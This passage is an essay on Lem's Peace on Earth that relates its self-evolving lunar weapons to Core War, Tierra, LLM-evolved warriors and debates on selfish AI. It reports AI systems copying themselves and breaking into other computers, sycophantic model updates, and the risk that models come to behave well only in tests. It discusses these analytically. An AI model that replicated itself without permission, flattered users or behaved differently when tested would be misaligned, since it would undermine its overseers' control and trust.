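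Limits on AI training would be easier to check than most people assume, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from orbit. But a limit based on the size of data centres would become outdated, as the guards on the Moon did. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that only a giant data centre could train today would need one sixty-fourth of the computing in four years, and a rule that covered only giant data centres would not cover it.

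### Where the comparison breaks

Like Lem's governments, AI developers start a process of trial and selection and learn what it has produced only by testing it afterwards. As in the novel, the public first feared what a rival might do with the machines and now also fears what the machines might do themselves. In both cases, the information that frightened people need is what the owners have the most reason to hide.

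Rivals in AI know much more about each other, though. Companies sell access to their models, so a competitor can test a new one on the day it comes out. Armies are more secretive, but their drones crash where the enemy can take them apart. Nobody could introduce a doctrine of ignorance under these conditions, and two governments that both overestimate their systems have at least some chance of discovering their mistake. Developers can also stop a training run and examine the result, whereas the governments in the novel can't inspect their weapons.

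The largest difference is financial. Lunar weapons are free to make and earn nothing, so signing the treaty rid Lem's governments of an expense, and that drove them to agree. AI is extremely expensive to develop, but it earns money in peacetime and is useful for far more than fighting. A country that agreed to limit it would lose income as well as military strength, and that loss of income may well prevent an agreement.

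## Weapons that evolve without anyone's purpose

In *Peace on Earth*, governments send programs to the Moon to breed better weapons, and Tichy comes home with a pocketful of dust that none of them ordered or can use. Lem doesn't narrate how the dust came about, so Tichy pieces it together from three people who are all partly guessing: a neurologist named Shapiro, the agent Kramer, and Professor Lax-Gugliborc, who invented the powder remote.

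### From weapons to dust

Their accounts fit together roughly like this:

1. The lunar programs contain locks to stop the sectors from attacking one another. The locks fail and the programs fight. Shapiro says that only the people who wrote a program could tell whether it slipped its locks by accident or by design.
2. The weapons divide into those for use against living opponents and those for use against machines.
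3. The fighting leaves fields of broken circuits, including materials that turn sunlight into electricity. Tiny fragments begin to copy themselves, and most kinds die out.
4. Some kinds survive by cooperating and joining into larger bodies. These are the selenocytes. Weapons built to destroy machines attack them and, like antibiotics, leave the resistant ones to multiply.
5. The selenocytes go from resisting attacks to making them, and begin to paralyse the last working weapons.
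6. They absorb Tichy's powder remote, which is also made of silicon polymers, and combine its abilities with their own.

On Earth, the dust gets out of the laboratories before the scientists understand what it is. The grains lie dormant while they multiply. Once they are dense enough, they all become active and erase every program but leave the computers intact, "like mummies". Kramer says the dust spares living things because it never had to deal with any on the Moon.

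A trigger that depends on crowding is realistic. Certain bacteria that live in squid glow only when many of them are together. Each releases a little of a chemical and lights up when there is a lot of it nearby, so they can act together without a central signal. But this mechanism works locally, so the dust should have become active first wherever it was thickest. In the novel, it strikes everywhere at once, a few minutes after eight in the morning.

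Lem's numbers are also too small. The evening before, the professor estimates that there are a few trillion grains. Three trillion grains would be one for every 170 square metres of the Earth's surface, so most computers wouldn't have had a single grain nearby.

### How a small advantage takes over

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or even life, so a machine that copies itself with occasional mistakes can meet all three.

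Suppose one kind of machine leaves 10% more copies per generation than another. Its numbers relative to the other kind grow by a factor of 1.1 each time, and after 100 generations by

1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

or roughly 14,000. If it started as one machine in 10,000, it now makes up 58% of the total, and after 150 generations it makes up more than 99%. For people, 100 generations take about 2,500 years. Machines that copied themselves once an hour would need four days.

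If the population size is steady and the number of copies each machine leaves varies at random, a single new machine with this advantage has only about an 18% chance of founding a lasting line. Most such lines die out by chance while they are still rare, so a useful change may have to occur several times before it spreads.

The robots that leave the most copies have the advantage, and they are not necessarily the best fighters. If 90 of 100 heavy robots survive each month of battle, but are so slow to build that the survivors add only nine, there are 99 after the first month. If only 50 of 100 small robots survive, but they build 60 more, there are 110. At these rates, after 100 months there are 37 heavy robots and about 1.4 million small ones.

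The flaw in the lunar programmes is that governments could reward victory but couldn't decide in advance what sort of thing would win. Once the fighting had wrecked the computers that chose the designs, nobody was rewarding victory any more, and anything that could copy itself from scrap had an advantage. Kramer explains that the winner is always "the side that packed the most punch in the least space".

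### Cancer, immunity and epidemic

At the start of the novel, Tichy repeats what he was told before the mission, that the war robots hate people. Nothing he learns afterwards supports this. When he wonders to what end order could have come out of the chaos on the Moon, the silent half of his brain taps back, "To no end. Like life on Earth." The professor also insists that the selenocytes have no intelligence and compares them to a giant anthill.

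Even the violence on the Moon is mostly a reaction, and it grew with the force the scouts used. According to the professor, two later missions carried the newest weapons, and the ground for miles around their landing sites disappeared under a fog that radar couldn't penetrate. Only Tichy's landing looks like part of a plan, and Kramer blames a programmer on Earth for that.

The characters use three medical comparisons, each suited to a different stage. Cancer fits the collapse of the lunar project. A cell that keeps dividing when it should stop leaves more descendants than its neighbours, until the growth kills the body that feeds it. The programs on the Moon multiply in the same way, harming the project they were supposed to serve.

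The professor compares the selenocytes to antibodies, though he admits the comparison isn't quite right. The similarity is that the cells that make antibodies mutate as they multiply during an infection, and those whose antibodies bind the germ best multiply most. But animals have immune systems because ancestors with better defences left more offspring. The Moon has no offspring, so nothing could have shaped the dust to protect it, and each kind of grain was only surviving.

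"Epidemic" is the best word for what happens on Earth. Tichy carries the dust without knowing it, as a traveller carries influenza, and nobody has to intend the result.

The merger with the remote is the least convincing part. Bacteria of different species exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and can use them because nearly all life shares one genetic code. The professor explains the merger by saying that both dusts consist of similar silicon polymers, but similar materials do not imply a shared code.

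### Dick's "Second Variety"

In Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy calls Lem's novel a longer and better version of "Second Variety", a 1953 short story by the American writer Philip K. Dick. In Dick's story, a nuclear war has ruined the Earth, and underground factories make small bladed robots called claws to kill Soviet soldiers. The factories begin to design new types by themselves, including one that looks like a wounded soldier and another that looks like a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers on both sides take pity on these robots and let them into their bunkers, where the robots kill everyone. At the end, an American officer gives a woman the only seat on a rocket to the secret Moon base, then discovers that she is another type of claw.

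Dick's story is about machines turning on their makers, since his claws hunt people and plan how to deceive them, whereas Lem's dust does neither. Murphy thinks Lem also had a radically different idea of how military robots would evolve, from large machines to swarms of tiny ones. Lem had already imagined such a swarm in *The Invincible* (1964).

Selection can explain both outcomes. Dick's claws live among soldiers who shoot anything that looks like a robot, so the types that pass for human get through. Lem's selenocytes evolve where there is nobody to deceive, and they become good at destroying other machines. Lem applies selection more carefully than Dick, since an ability that never helped on the Moon would not have been selected for there. The dust therefore spares people only because of where it evolved. If the same weapons had fought among villages, they would have adapted to the people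 there as well.

### Core War

Kramer traces the disaster to Core War, a real game that the Canadian computer scientist A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in May 1984, the year Lem finished the novel. Players write short programs called warriors and put them into the memory of a simulated computer, usually a ring of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. The warriors take turns carrying out one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including cells that hold another warrior's code. A warrior crashes if it tries to run a cell that contains only data, and the last warrior still running wins.

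One of Dewdney's examples, Dwarf, is four instructions long. It puts a "bomb" into every fifth cell, so it will eventually hit any stationary warrior with five or more instructions. Imp has one instruction, which copies itself into the next cell and then runs there, so it can slip between the bombs. Kramer's remark about packing the most punch into the least space often holds for this game.

Kramer mentions Dwarf along with Creeper and Darwin, but the last two weren't Core War programs. Creeper was an experimental program from 1971 that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Darwin was a 1961 game in which programs tried to stop one another from running.

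None of these programs could have evolved into selenocytes. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, then a biologist at the University of Delaware, observed that Core War programs and computer viruses can copy themselves but, fortunately, can't evolve. He explained that ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks it. Some versions of the Core War language have only ten operations, but each instruction also contains numbers, so there are about 100 billion possible instructions, and a random change will rarely produce one that works.

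### Tierra

Ray therefore designed a simulated computer, Tierra, whose programs could survive small changes. Its language has 32 instructions and no numbers. To jump to another place, a program gives a short pattern of zeros and ones instead of an address, and the computer searches nearby for the opposite pattern, much as a molecule in a cell binds to another that fits it.

Ray wrote one creature by hand, 80 instructions long, and put it into a memory with room for 60,000. The creature finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself into it. The copy then runs independently. When the memory is about 80% full, a program called the reaper begins removing creatures, generally the oldest and those that make the most errors. The computer flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one in 12 to 31 of the first creature's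 offspring has a copying error. Ray did not reward creatures for anything besides surviving and copying themselves.

A parasite can arise from a single flipped bit. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the creature's copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the creature. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the creature stops measuring itself too early and records its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring are too short to include the copying routine, but they can still reproduce by using a neighbour's, because creatures in Tierra can run one another's code, although they can't overwrite it. The short creatures also have little more than half as much to copy. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

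Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next. When Ray put a parasite between two hosts of a certain 79-instruction type, it multiplied a little and soon died out, though the parasite could live indefinitely in a stable cycle with the original 80-instruction creature. Later a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. When a parasite ran the copying routine of some later hosts, they kept control of its processor and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. After that came creatures that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited the groups. The smallest creature to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first one, according to the University of Delaware Messenger, while the largest had more than 23,000.

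Ray's results strikingly resemble the novel, which Lem finished seven years before Ray published them. Short parasites thrive, hosts become resistant, defence turns into attack, and some creatures come to depend on cooperation, though nobody designed any of this into the first creature.

Ray did design the world in which this happened. He wrote a working ancestor, an error-tolerant programming language and a rule that protected each creature's memory, and supplied the electricity. Lem's selenocytes have to start from the rubble of ordinary military computers, which is much harder. A 2024 study by researchers at Google and elsewhere makes that step look less implausible. They filled a simulated memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, then repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result and split it again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, though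 nobody had written one. The language was again very simple, and the researchers' computer did the joining and splitting.

### Warriors written by a language model

Random changes break Core War programs, but a language model can suggest changes that make sense. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a short manual and asked it to write warriors and improve existing ones. They let the warriors fight, kept good ones with different styles of play, and asked the model to change those again.

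Their scoring system rewards both survival and killing. A battle between two warriors is worth two points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the other gets 1.5.

Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat only 1.7% of the human-designed warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs, with 1,000 attempts at improvement each time. At least one evolved warrior could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human designs, but the average evolved warrior could do so with only 27.9%. Most had become specialists, good against one opponent and weak against others.

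The main experiment worked more like an arms race. In each round, the model evolved a warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, and the champions gradually got better against human designs they had never faced. One evolved warrior beat about 80% of those designs. The best warriors generally split into many simultaneous threads, since an opponent had to stop every thread to win. The researchers had rewarded winning, and being hard to kill completely turned out to be a good way to win.

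When each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the researchers often found three warriors that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Making each new warrior face all the earlier champions reduced the number of these circles by 77%. A computer in one of Lem's lunar sectors that tested each weapon only against the newest countermeasure could thus go round in such circles for decades while its government believed the weapons were steadily improving.

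The researchers repeated the process from 96 different starting points. The warriors' code stayed as varied as ever, but their behaviour slowly became more alike. The effect is weak and shows up only in comparisons of many runs. Still, like Lenski's results with bacteria, it suggests that rival arsenals might evolve similar strengths.

This is still breeding, because the warriors don't determine which of them the model alters next and can't run outside the simulated computer. Kumar and colleagues chose Core War partly for this containment.

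### Does competition produce selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same theory to AI in general. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers make many AI systems that differ from one another.
2. New systems take over features of old ones, especially successful ones.
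3. Systems that win users, money and influence spread more than others.
4. Traits that help a system spread can do so at people's expense.
5. So competition will tend to produce systems that put their own spread above human interests.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. The word doesn't imply a motive. Lem's dust is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor, even if everyone involved is pleased.

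The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development resembles domestication more than life in the wild. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the animals they could live with, and developers can likewise choose obedient, unaggressive systems. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry grants that blind selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in computers as well as in nature, but he disputes that AI is evolving blindly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive, even sycophantic, and gives it no reason to want power.

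Sycophancy is an awkward example for this side because it can spread by pleasing users while harming them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people too much, although users had liked it in tests. When the company retired GPT-4o in August, so many users protested that it brought the model back within days, which didn't require the model to have any wish to survive.

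Breeders can also select for traits they don't notice, which limits how much their foresight helps. In Asian rice fields, a weed called barnyard grass has evolved to look like young rice because farmers pull up the plants they recognize as weeds. If developers remove every AI system that misbehaves in tests, they may similarly end up with some that behave well only in tests.

The argument from domestication is weakest for weapons. People have bred fighting dogs as well as lapdogs, and armies likewise want drones that are dangerous to the enemy but obedient to their owners. In a war, an army may have little time to test whether its drones obey.

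A 2026 dispute in *PNAS* concerned how long people will keep doing the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from the environment. On Lem's Moon, the first turns into the second when the programs destroy one another. An AI ecosystem could also change much faster than a natural one. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that AI could pass on what it learned during its lifetime and improve its own design without waiting for lucky mutations.

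Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought the three scientists had exaggerated how close it was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can fail, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. For example, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, since there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures at that rate. In a million uses, that would mean about 300 failures.

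The three scientists want humans to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, their critics Rana and Singh (2026) find the two scenarios useful but too vague for regulators, who would need a measurable point at which an AI system counts as able to evolve.

### Software that copies itself

Software has been copying itself for decades. In November 1988, a year after the Polish edition of *Peace on Earth*, a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread to several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris made it install itself one time in seven anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines became very slow, which Morris hadn't intended.

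The Slammer worm of January 2003 fits Kramer's maxim even better. It was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the vulnerable computers, at least 75,000. Cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights, although Slammer didn't erase anything and a restart removed it.

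But Slammer could infect only machines running certain Microsoft database software. An attack on every program in the world would have to work on thousands of different systems, many of them not connected to a network. Even the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights and closed surgeries in July 2024 crashed only about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Lem's dust avoids this problem because it physically drifts into the machines. It would still have trouble with compact discs, which store data as pits in plastic, because it would have to damage a disc to erase it.

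Some AI systems can now copy themselves too. In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could do it. According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have also copied themselves without anyone explicitly telling them to, and have broken into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues don't call these experimental results evolution. Selection can't act on perfect copies of a model, because they are all the same. For evolution to begin, copies would have to change, pass on the changes and compete for computers without people choosing the winners.

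Size is a disadvantage in that competition. Sending a 500-gigabyte model over a fast one-gigabit connection takes more than an hour, while sending Slammer takes three millionths of a second. The copy then needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity to run, and the owner of the chips may notice. Selection for fast copying would favour something small and stupid, as it did in Tierra. However, the comparison is only partly reassuring, because a large model can find new ways into a computer and Slammer couldn't.

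### Machines that build machines

Copying a physical machine is much harder than copying software, which can run on computers that already exist. AI can't mine its own copper or run its own power stations, so people could stop it from spreading by cutting off its materials and electricity. Lem's Moon lacks this safeguard because the machines there already mine, manufacture and run on sunlight.

John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s that a self-copying machine must contain a description of itself and use it twice, first as instructions for building the new machine and then as a text to copy into it. If an error gets into the description, all later machines inherit it, so such machines could evolve. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in these two ways.

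In 1980 a NASA study proposed a factory on the Moon that would build more factories from lunar soil, using solar power. The first would weigh about 100 tons and copy itself in a year. Yearly doubling would turn one factory into more than a million in 20 years. But the plan, which NASA never carried out, relied on Earth for the parts that were hardest to make, such as microchips. If these made up 4% of each factory's weight, the factories built in the twentieth year would need about two million tons of them.

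Nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, though some real systems can do part of this. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, could make about half of its own parts, not counting the screws, but a person had to put them together. In 2021 American researchers reported that clumps of frog cells swimming in a dish could push loose cells together into new clumps that did the same. The process lasted a few generations and depended on the researchers to supply the cells, which the clumps assembled but did not make.

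Selenocytes would have to reproduce at the size of a virus. Real viruses can be that small because they use the machinery of the cells they infect, and every known organism that reproduces without a host is larger. Selenocytes would also have to extract silicon from sand, which factories do by heating quartz with carbon to about 2,000 °C. They also need selenium, which is rarer than silver in the Earth's crust. Lem may have chosen selenium because it is named after the Moon.

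## How the two works have been read

Some readers take Lem's two works as forecasts, others as satires on military thinking, and others as philosophical experiments. Lem encouraged all three readings at one time or another. But weapons hardly matter in his commentary on *Peace on Earth*, where he wrote that the novel only looks like political fiction. He had wanted to imagine two independent consciousnesses developing in one brain, and had read a great deal of the professional literature to do so. He estimated that this part of the book was 80% science and 20% invention.

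Lem had given an American critic a different account in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1986). Csicsery-Ronay asked him why he had gone back to novels with plots after years of imaginary reviews. Lem named *Peace on Earth* among these novels and suggested three reasons: the growing hostility between East and West, the growing reality of "Star Wars", and his own dilemmas as a Pole. So he probably had Reagan's project in mind when he wrote the novel, whatever he knew of it when he wrote the mock review.

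Both statements could be true, since politics can prompt a book about something else. But Lem also told Csicsery-Ronay that he never planned his books, and that when he started *Solaris* he didn't know the planet would have an ocean. So any intention he described afterwards was partly a reconstruction, and he called his three reasons "just my hypothesis".

In the same interview he called the mock reviews "entirely serious" and said that he kept ideas he thought impossible for his comic books. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, lists *Peace on Earth* among the comic ones. But it is hard to treat only the mock review as a sincere forecast, because Lem also said that he had been mixing the two manners since the 1960s, and Tichy repeats much of the mock review almost word for word in the novel.

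An advantage of the philosophical reading is that it doesn't depend on whether or when Lem's predictions come true. Lem told Federman (1983) that cognition was what mattered to him, and he told Csicsery-Ronay that he wanted to create models of the main problems ahead. Dzida (2022), reviewing the anthology *Philosophical Lem*, gives its theme as "not what Lem predicted, but what Lem thought about". In Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), the literary scholar Jerzy Jarzębski also says that Lem's greatness didn't lie in being a step ahead of scientific discoveries. On this view, the doctrine of ignorance is worth studying even if nobody ever sends a weapon to the Moon, and it can fail only through a bad premise or a bad inference.

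### Tichy's divided brain

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum since the 1940s to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing patients who had had this surgery in the 1960s, and Sperry shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 1981. In *Medical imaginaries and the future horizons of consciousness physiology in the work*, Sierra (2021) names Gazzaniga's books as Lem's source.

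In one famous test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's foot to the speaking half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the other half, and told him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel, to go with the snow. The speaking half hadn't seen any snow, but the patient explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of Tichy that speaks also narrates the novel, so his explanations deserve some suspicion, including one he accepts from Kramer.

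The experts in the novel disagree about what the cut has done to him. Some think his silent half is a computer without a soul, some that it is conscious but can't speak, and others that he has two partly separate selves. Scientists still disagree too. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say when something appeared on either side of their view but couldn't compare pictures across the two sides. The researchers concluded that the cut had divided perception but not consciousness.

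The injury also matters to the weapons plot, because it keeps the secret services from finding out what Tichy learned on the Moon. This protects the doctrine of ignorance for a while. Culture.pl suggests that the injury also keeps Tichy safe from his own employers.

In *Peace on Earth*, the secret services pursue the knowledge in Tichy's head when they should be worried about the dust from his pocket, which is already multiplying. The dust would have spread even if the halves of his brain had never been separated, so his injury drives the spy story but doesn't cause the catastrophe.

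Lem's neuroscience is weakest here. The two halves of a split brain normally see much the same scene, because the eyes keep moving. To show a picture to only one half, researchers have to flash it to one side of the visual field for a fraction of a second. Patients also keep most of their memories from before the operation. One half could hardly hold the only memory of a whole Moon landing, so this idea probably belongs to Lem's 20%.

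Jarzębski called his afterword to the novel "Planetary Callotomy", after Lem's word for the cut that divides Tichy's brain, and linked that brain to the divided world. East and West share a planet as the two halves of the brain share a body, and each has to guess what the other is doing. The comparison is loose, because both blocs could talk and had embassies and spies, but it fits the Earth and the Moon better. After the treaty, the weapons on the Moon act but can't report to Earth, and governments speak for arsenals they know nothing about, much as the patient explained the shovel without knowing why it had been chosen.

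Jarzębski also noticed that several of Lem's books end with the destruction of information. In *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), all the paper on Earth crumbles, and in *The Invincible* the swarm wipes people's memories. By 1984 Lem had been using this kind of disaster for more than twenty years, so he is less likely to have worked out the ending of *Peace on Earth* by reasoning about how weapons would evolve.

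The critic Wojciech Orliński takes a more political view in a 2007 book on Lem. He thinks the novel turns the ideas of the mock review into a story and reflects Lem's worries about the world situation. The first point is hard to dispute, since Tichy reads the invented history in the novel. But nothing in the mock review corresponds to the divided brain. Apart from the treaty, it was Lem's main addition, which may be why he stressed it in his commentary.

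### The reviews of 1986 and 1994

In *Attack of the Killer Synsects*, his *New York Times* review of *One Human Minute*, Jonas (1986) wrote that mockery alone would soon have grown tiresome because Lem had set up the targets himself. He found a deeper purpose in the book's lessons about chance, and argued that readers need some statistics to understand why synsects make better weapons than supercomputers and superbombs.

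A simple example supports him. If a single bomber has an even chance of getting through, the commander can't know whether it will arrive. If each of a million synsects has the same chance, then about 95% of the time between 499,000 and 501,000 of them will arrive, so the commander can count on about half, unless fog or jamming stops them all at once.

Reviewers in 1994 disagreed about how exciting the novel was. *Publishers Weekly* enjoyed its humour and "breathless pace", and thought Lem's Cold War parody didn't seem dated. *Kirkus Reviews* wrote that Lem "doesn't so much write novels as conduct thought experiments", and found this one witty but short of "visceral clout". The *Kirkus* reviewer also wrote that the lunar weapons use Tichy to carry out a successful invasion. That would mean the dust had a plan, but Lem's professor says it couldn't have one. The mistake is easy to make because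 the characters spend most of the book expecting an invasion. Neither reviewer asked whether anyone might build such weapons.

### A roboticist and an economist

Robin Murphy, a roboticist who reviewed the novel for Robohub in 2022, admires the swarms and the remote-controlled bodies but points out that Lem skips over power and communication. Her main objection concerns a dachshund, one of the shapes Tichy's powder remote can take. Lem thought about how the machine would change shape but assumed Tichy could then simply move in it. A person's limbs don't match a dog's, a dog sees from much lower down, and operators tire quickly even with robots shaped like people. Murphy thinks Tichy would need a program to translate his intentions into a dog's movements, which she calls a hard, open research question.

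She was also skeptical of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remote-controlled robots, because its organizers seemed to assume that a humanoid body would be easy to control. At the final two months later, a judge with only brief training used the winning robot, from the University of Bonn, to complete all ten tasks in under six minutes. People can also adapt to stranger bodies. In 2015 Andrea Stevenson Won and colleagues reported that people in virtual reality quickly learned to use a third arm. Neither result involved a body with four legs or a mist of thirty billion grains. Nobody could steer the grains one by one, so software would have to do nearly all the steering, and Tichy's best remote would be a swarm that follows commands.

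The economist Tyler Cowen makes the boldest claim for Lem as a forecaster in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones*, a June 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The post consists of five extracts from the mock review, plus the headline and two short sentences. Taken literally, the headline is wrong, because armies already had drones. Israel used them over Lebanon in June 1982 to find and deceive Syrian air defences. Lem added tiny size, enormous numbers and the absence of a pilot. Cowen leaves out the artificial hurricanes and the computer in the cabinet, but even his extracts include insects with stingers of fissionable metal.

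### Resemblance, citation and influence

To show that Lem influenced a weapon's development, one would need evidence that people read him first and acted differently because of it. Resemblance is not enough, since a weapon can resemble one of his even if nobody who worked on it had read him. Citing him afterwards, as Murphy and Cowen do, does not show influence either.

Such evidence does exist for another novelist, Thomas Easton. Stahl's *Life is War*, a 2014 essay on weapons that use or imitate animals, reports that the vision for DARPA's project to steer live insects with implanted chips came from Easton's 1990 novel *Sparrowhawk*. Easton was an invited speaker at the project's first meeting.

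Nobody has shown anything comparable for Lem. Stahl discusses fiction about robot animals and insects, from Ray Bradbury and Philip K. Dick to Hollywood films, but never mentions him. Crogan doesn't mention him either, and traces military interest in swarms to a 2000 RAND study by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, later work at CNAS, and the robotics of the 1980s. Stahl's omission is stronger evidence against Lem's influence than Crogan's, because Stahl was looking for this kind of book. Crogan wasn't, and engineers seldom cite novels. An officer may have read *One Human Minute* in 1986 and learned something from it without saying so, but there is no good evidence that either work influenced the debate on autonomous weapons.

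The resemblances may have a common source. Arquilla and Ronfeldt used ants, bees, wolves and the immune system as examples, and Lem had used insects and the immune system earlier. Stahl also quotes the philosopher Brian Massumi, who wrote after Hurricane Katrina of a "war-weather continuum" in which officials treat storms and attacks as a single kind of threat. His idea is very close to the future Lem described, but the hurricane is enough to explain it.

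Jarzębski told Academia that people credit Lem with the concept of hybrid warfare, but he didn't say who. Frank Hoffman, an American military analyst, popularized the term in 2007 for enemies that combine regular troops, guerrillas, terrorism and crime. Lem's secret attacks are closer to what European politicians now mean by the term, but this resemblance doesn't show that they got the idea from him. Lem had already made fun of this kind of inference. His narrator sees that two ideas look alike and concludes that Washington adopted a doctrine from *His Master's Voice*.

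### Why a fictional forecast is hard to score

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Lem's historians give no probabilities, but they report everything as fact, which amounts to 100%. Each correct prediction then scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1, so Lem would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time to beat 0.25. This is harsh, since Lem probably wasn't certain of anything, but the scorer would have to guess any other probability.

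Vague dates cause the opposite problem. The historians write in 2105, and many of their claims have no earlier date. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year after 1983 has about a 10% chance of happening by 1988 and more than a 90% chance by 2105. An undated forecast can come true at any time before 2105, but no one can show that it failed until then. Cowen quotes none of the few forecasts that Lem did date, such as the price of an aircraft in 2000, although they are the fairest tests.

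A selective list of correct predictions is nearly useless as a measure of accuracy. Suppose the mock review contains 60 predictions. An admirer who quotes the best five will have five correct ones whether 12 of the 60 came true or 50. The same selection happens among authors. If a thousand stories each contain one guess with a 1% chance of being right, about ten guesses will come true by luck, and people will remember those. Lem also wasn't the only writer with his idea, since the German writer Ernst Jünger had imagined tiny artificial bees, with hints of a military use, in *The Glass Bees* (1957).

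Readers can also explain away a failed prediction. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he had often been wrong about details, but "the strategic movements of civilizations I fathomed rather well". This claim is hard to refute if he can decide afterwards what counts as a detail. For example, most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, which matters little to someone asking whether weapons get smaller but is a serious failure of prediction to someone asking whether people leave the battlefield.

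A fairer method is to list every claim before checking any of them, decide what would count as a miss, and compare the result with what well-informed people expected at the time. In 2022 Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research scored several hundred predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, mostly from nonfiction, where a writer usually means what he says. With Lem, a scorer would first have to separate the forecasts from the jokes, and sometimes both are in the same sentence. For example, a scorer shouldn't penalize Lem if his figure of 97.8% for the share of jobs that need no intelligence is wrong, but should score his claim that most jobs need none.
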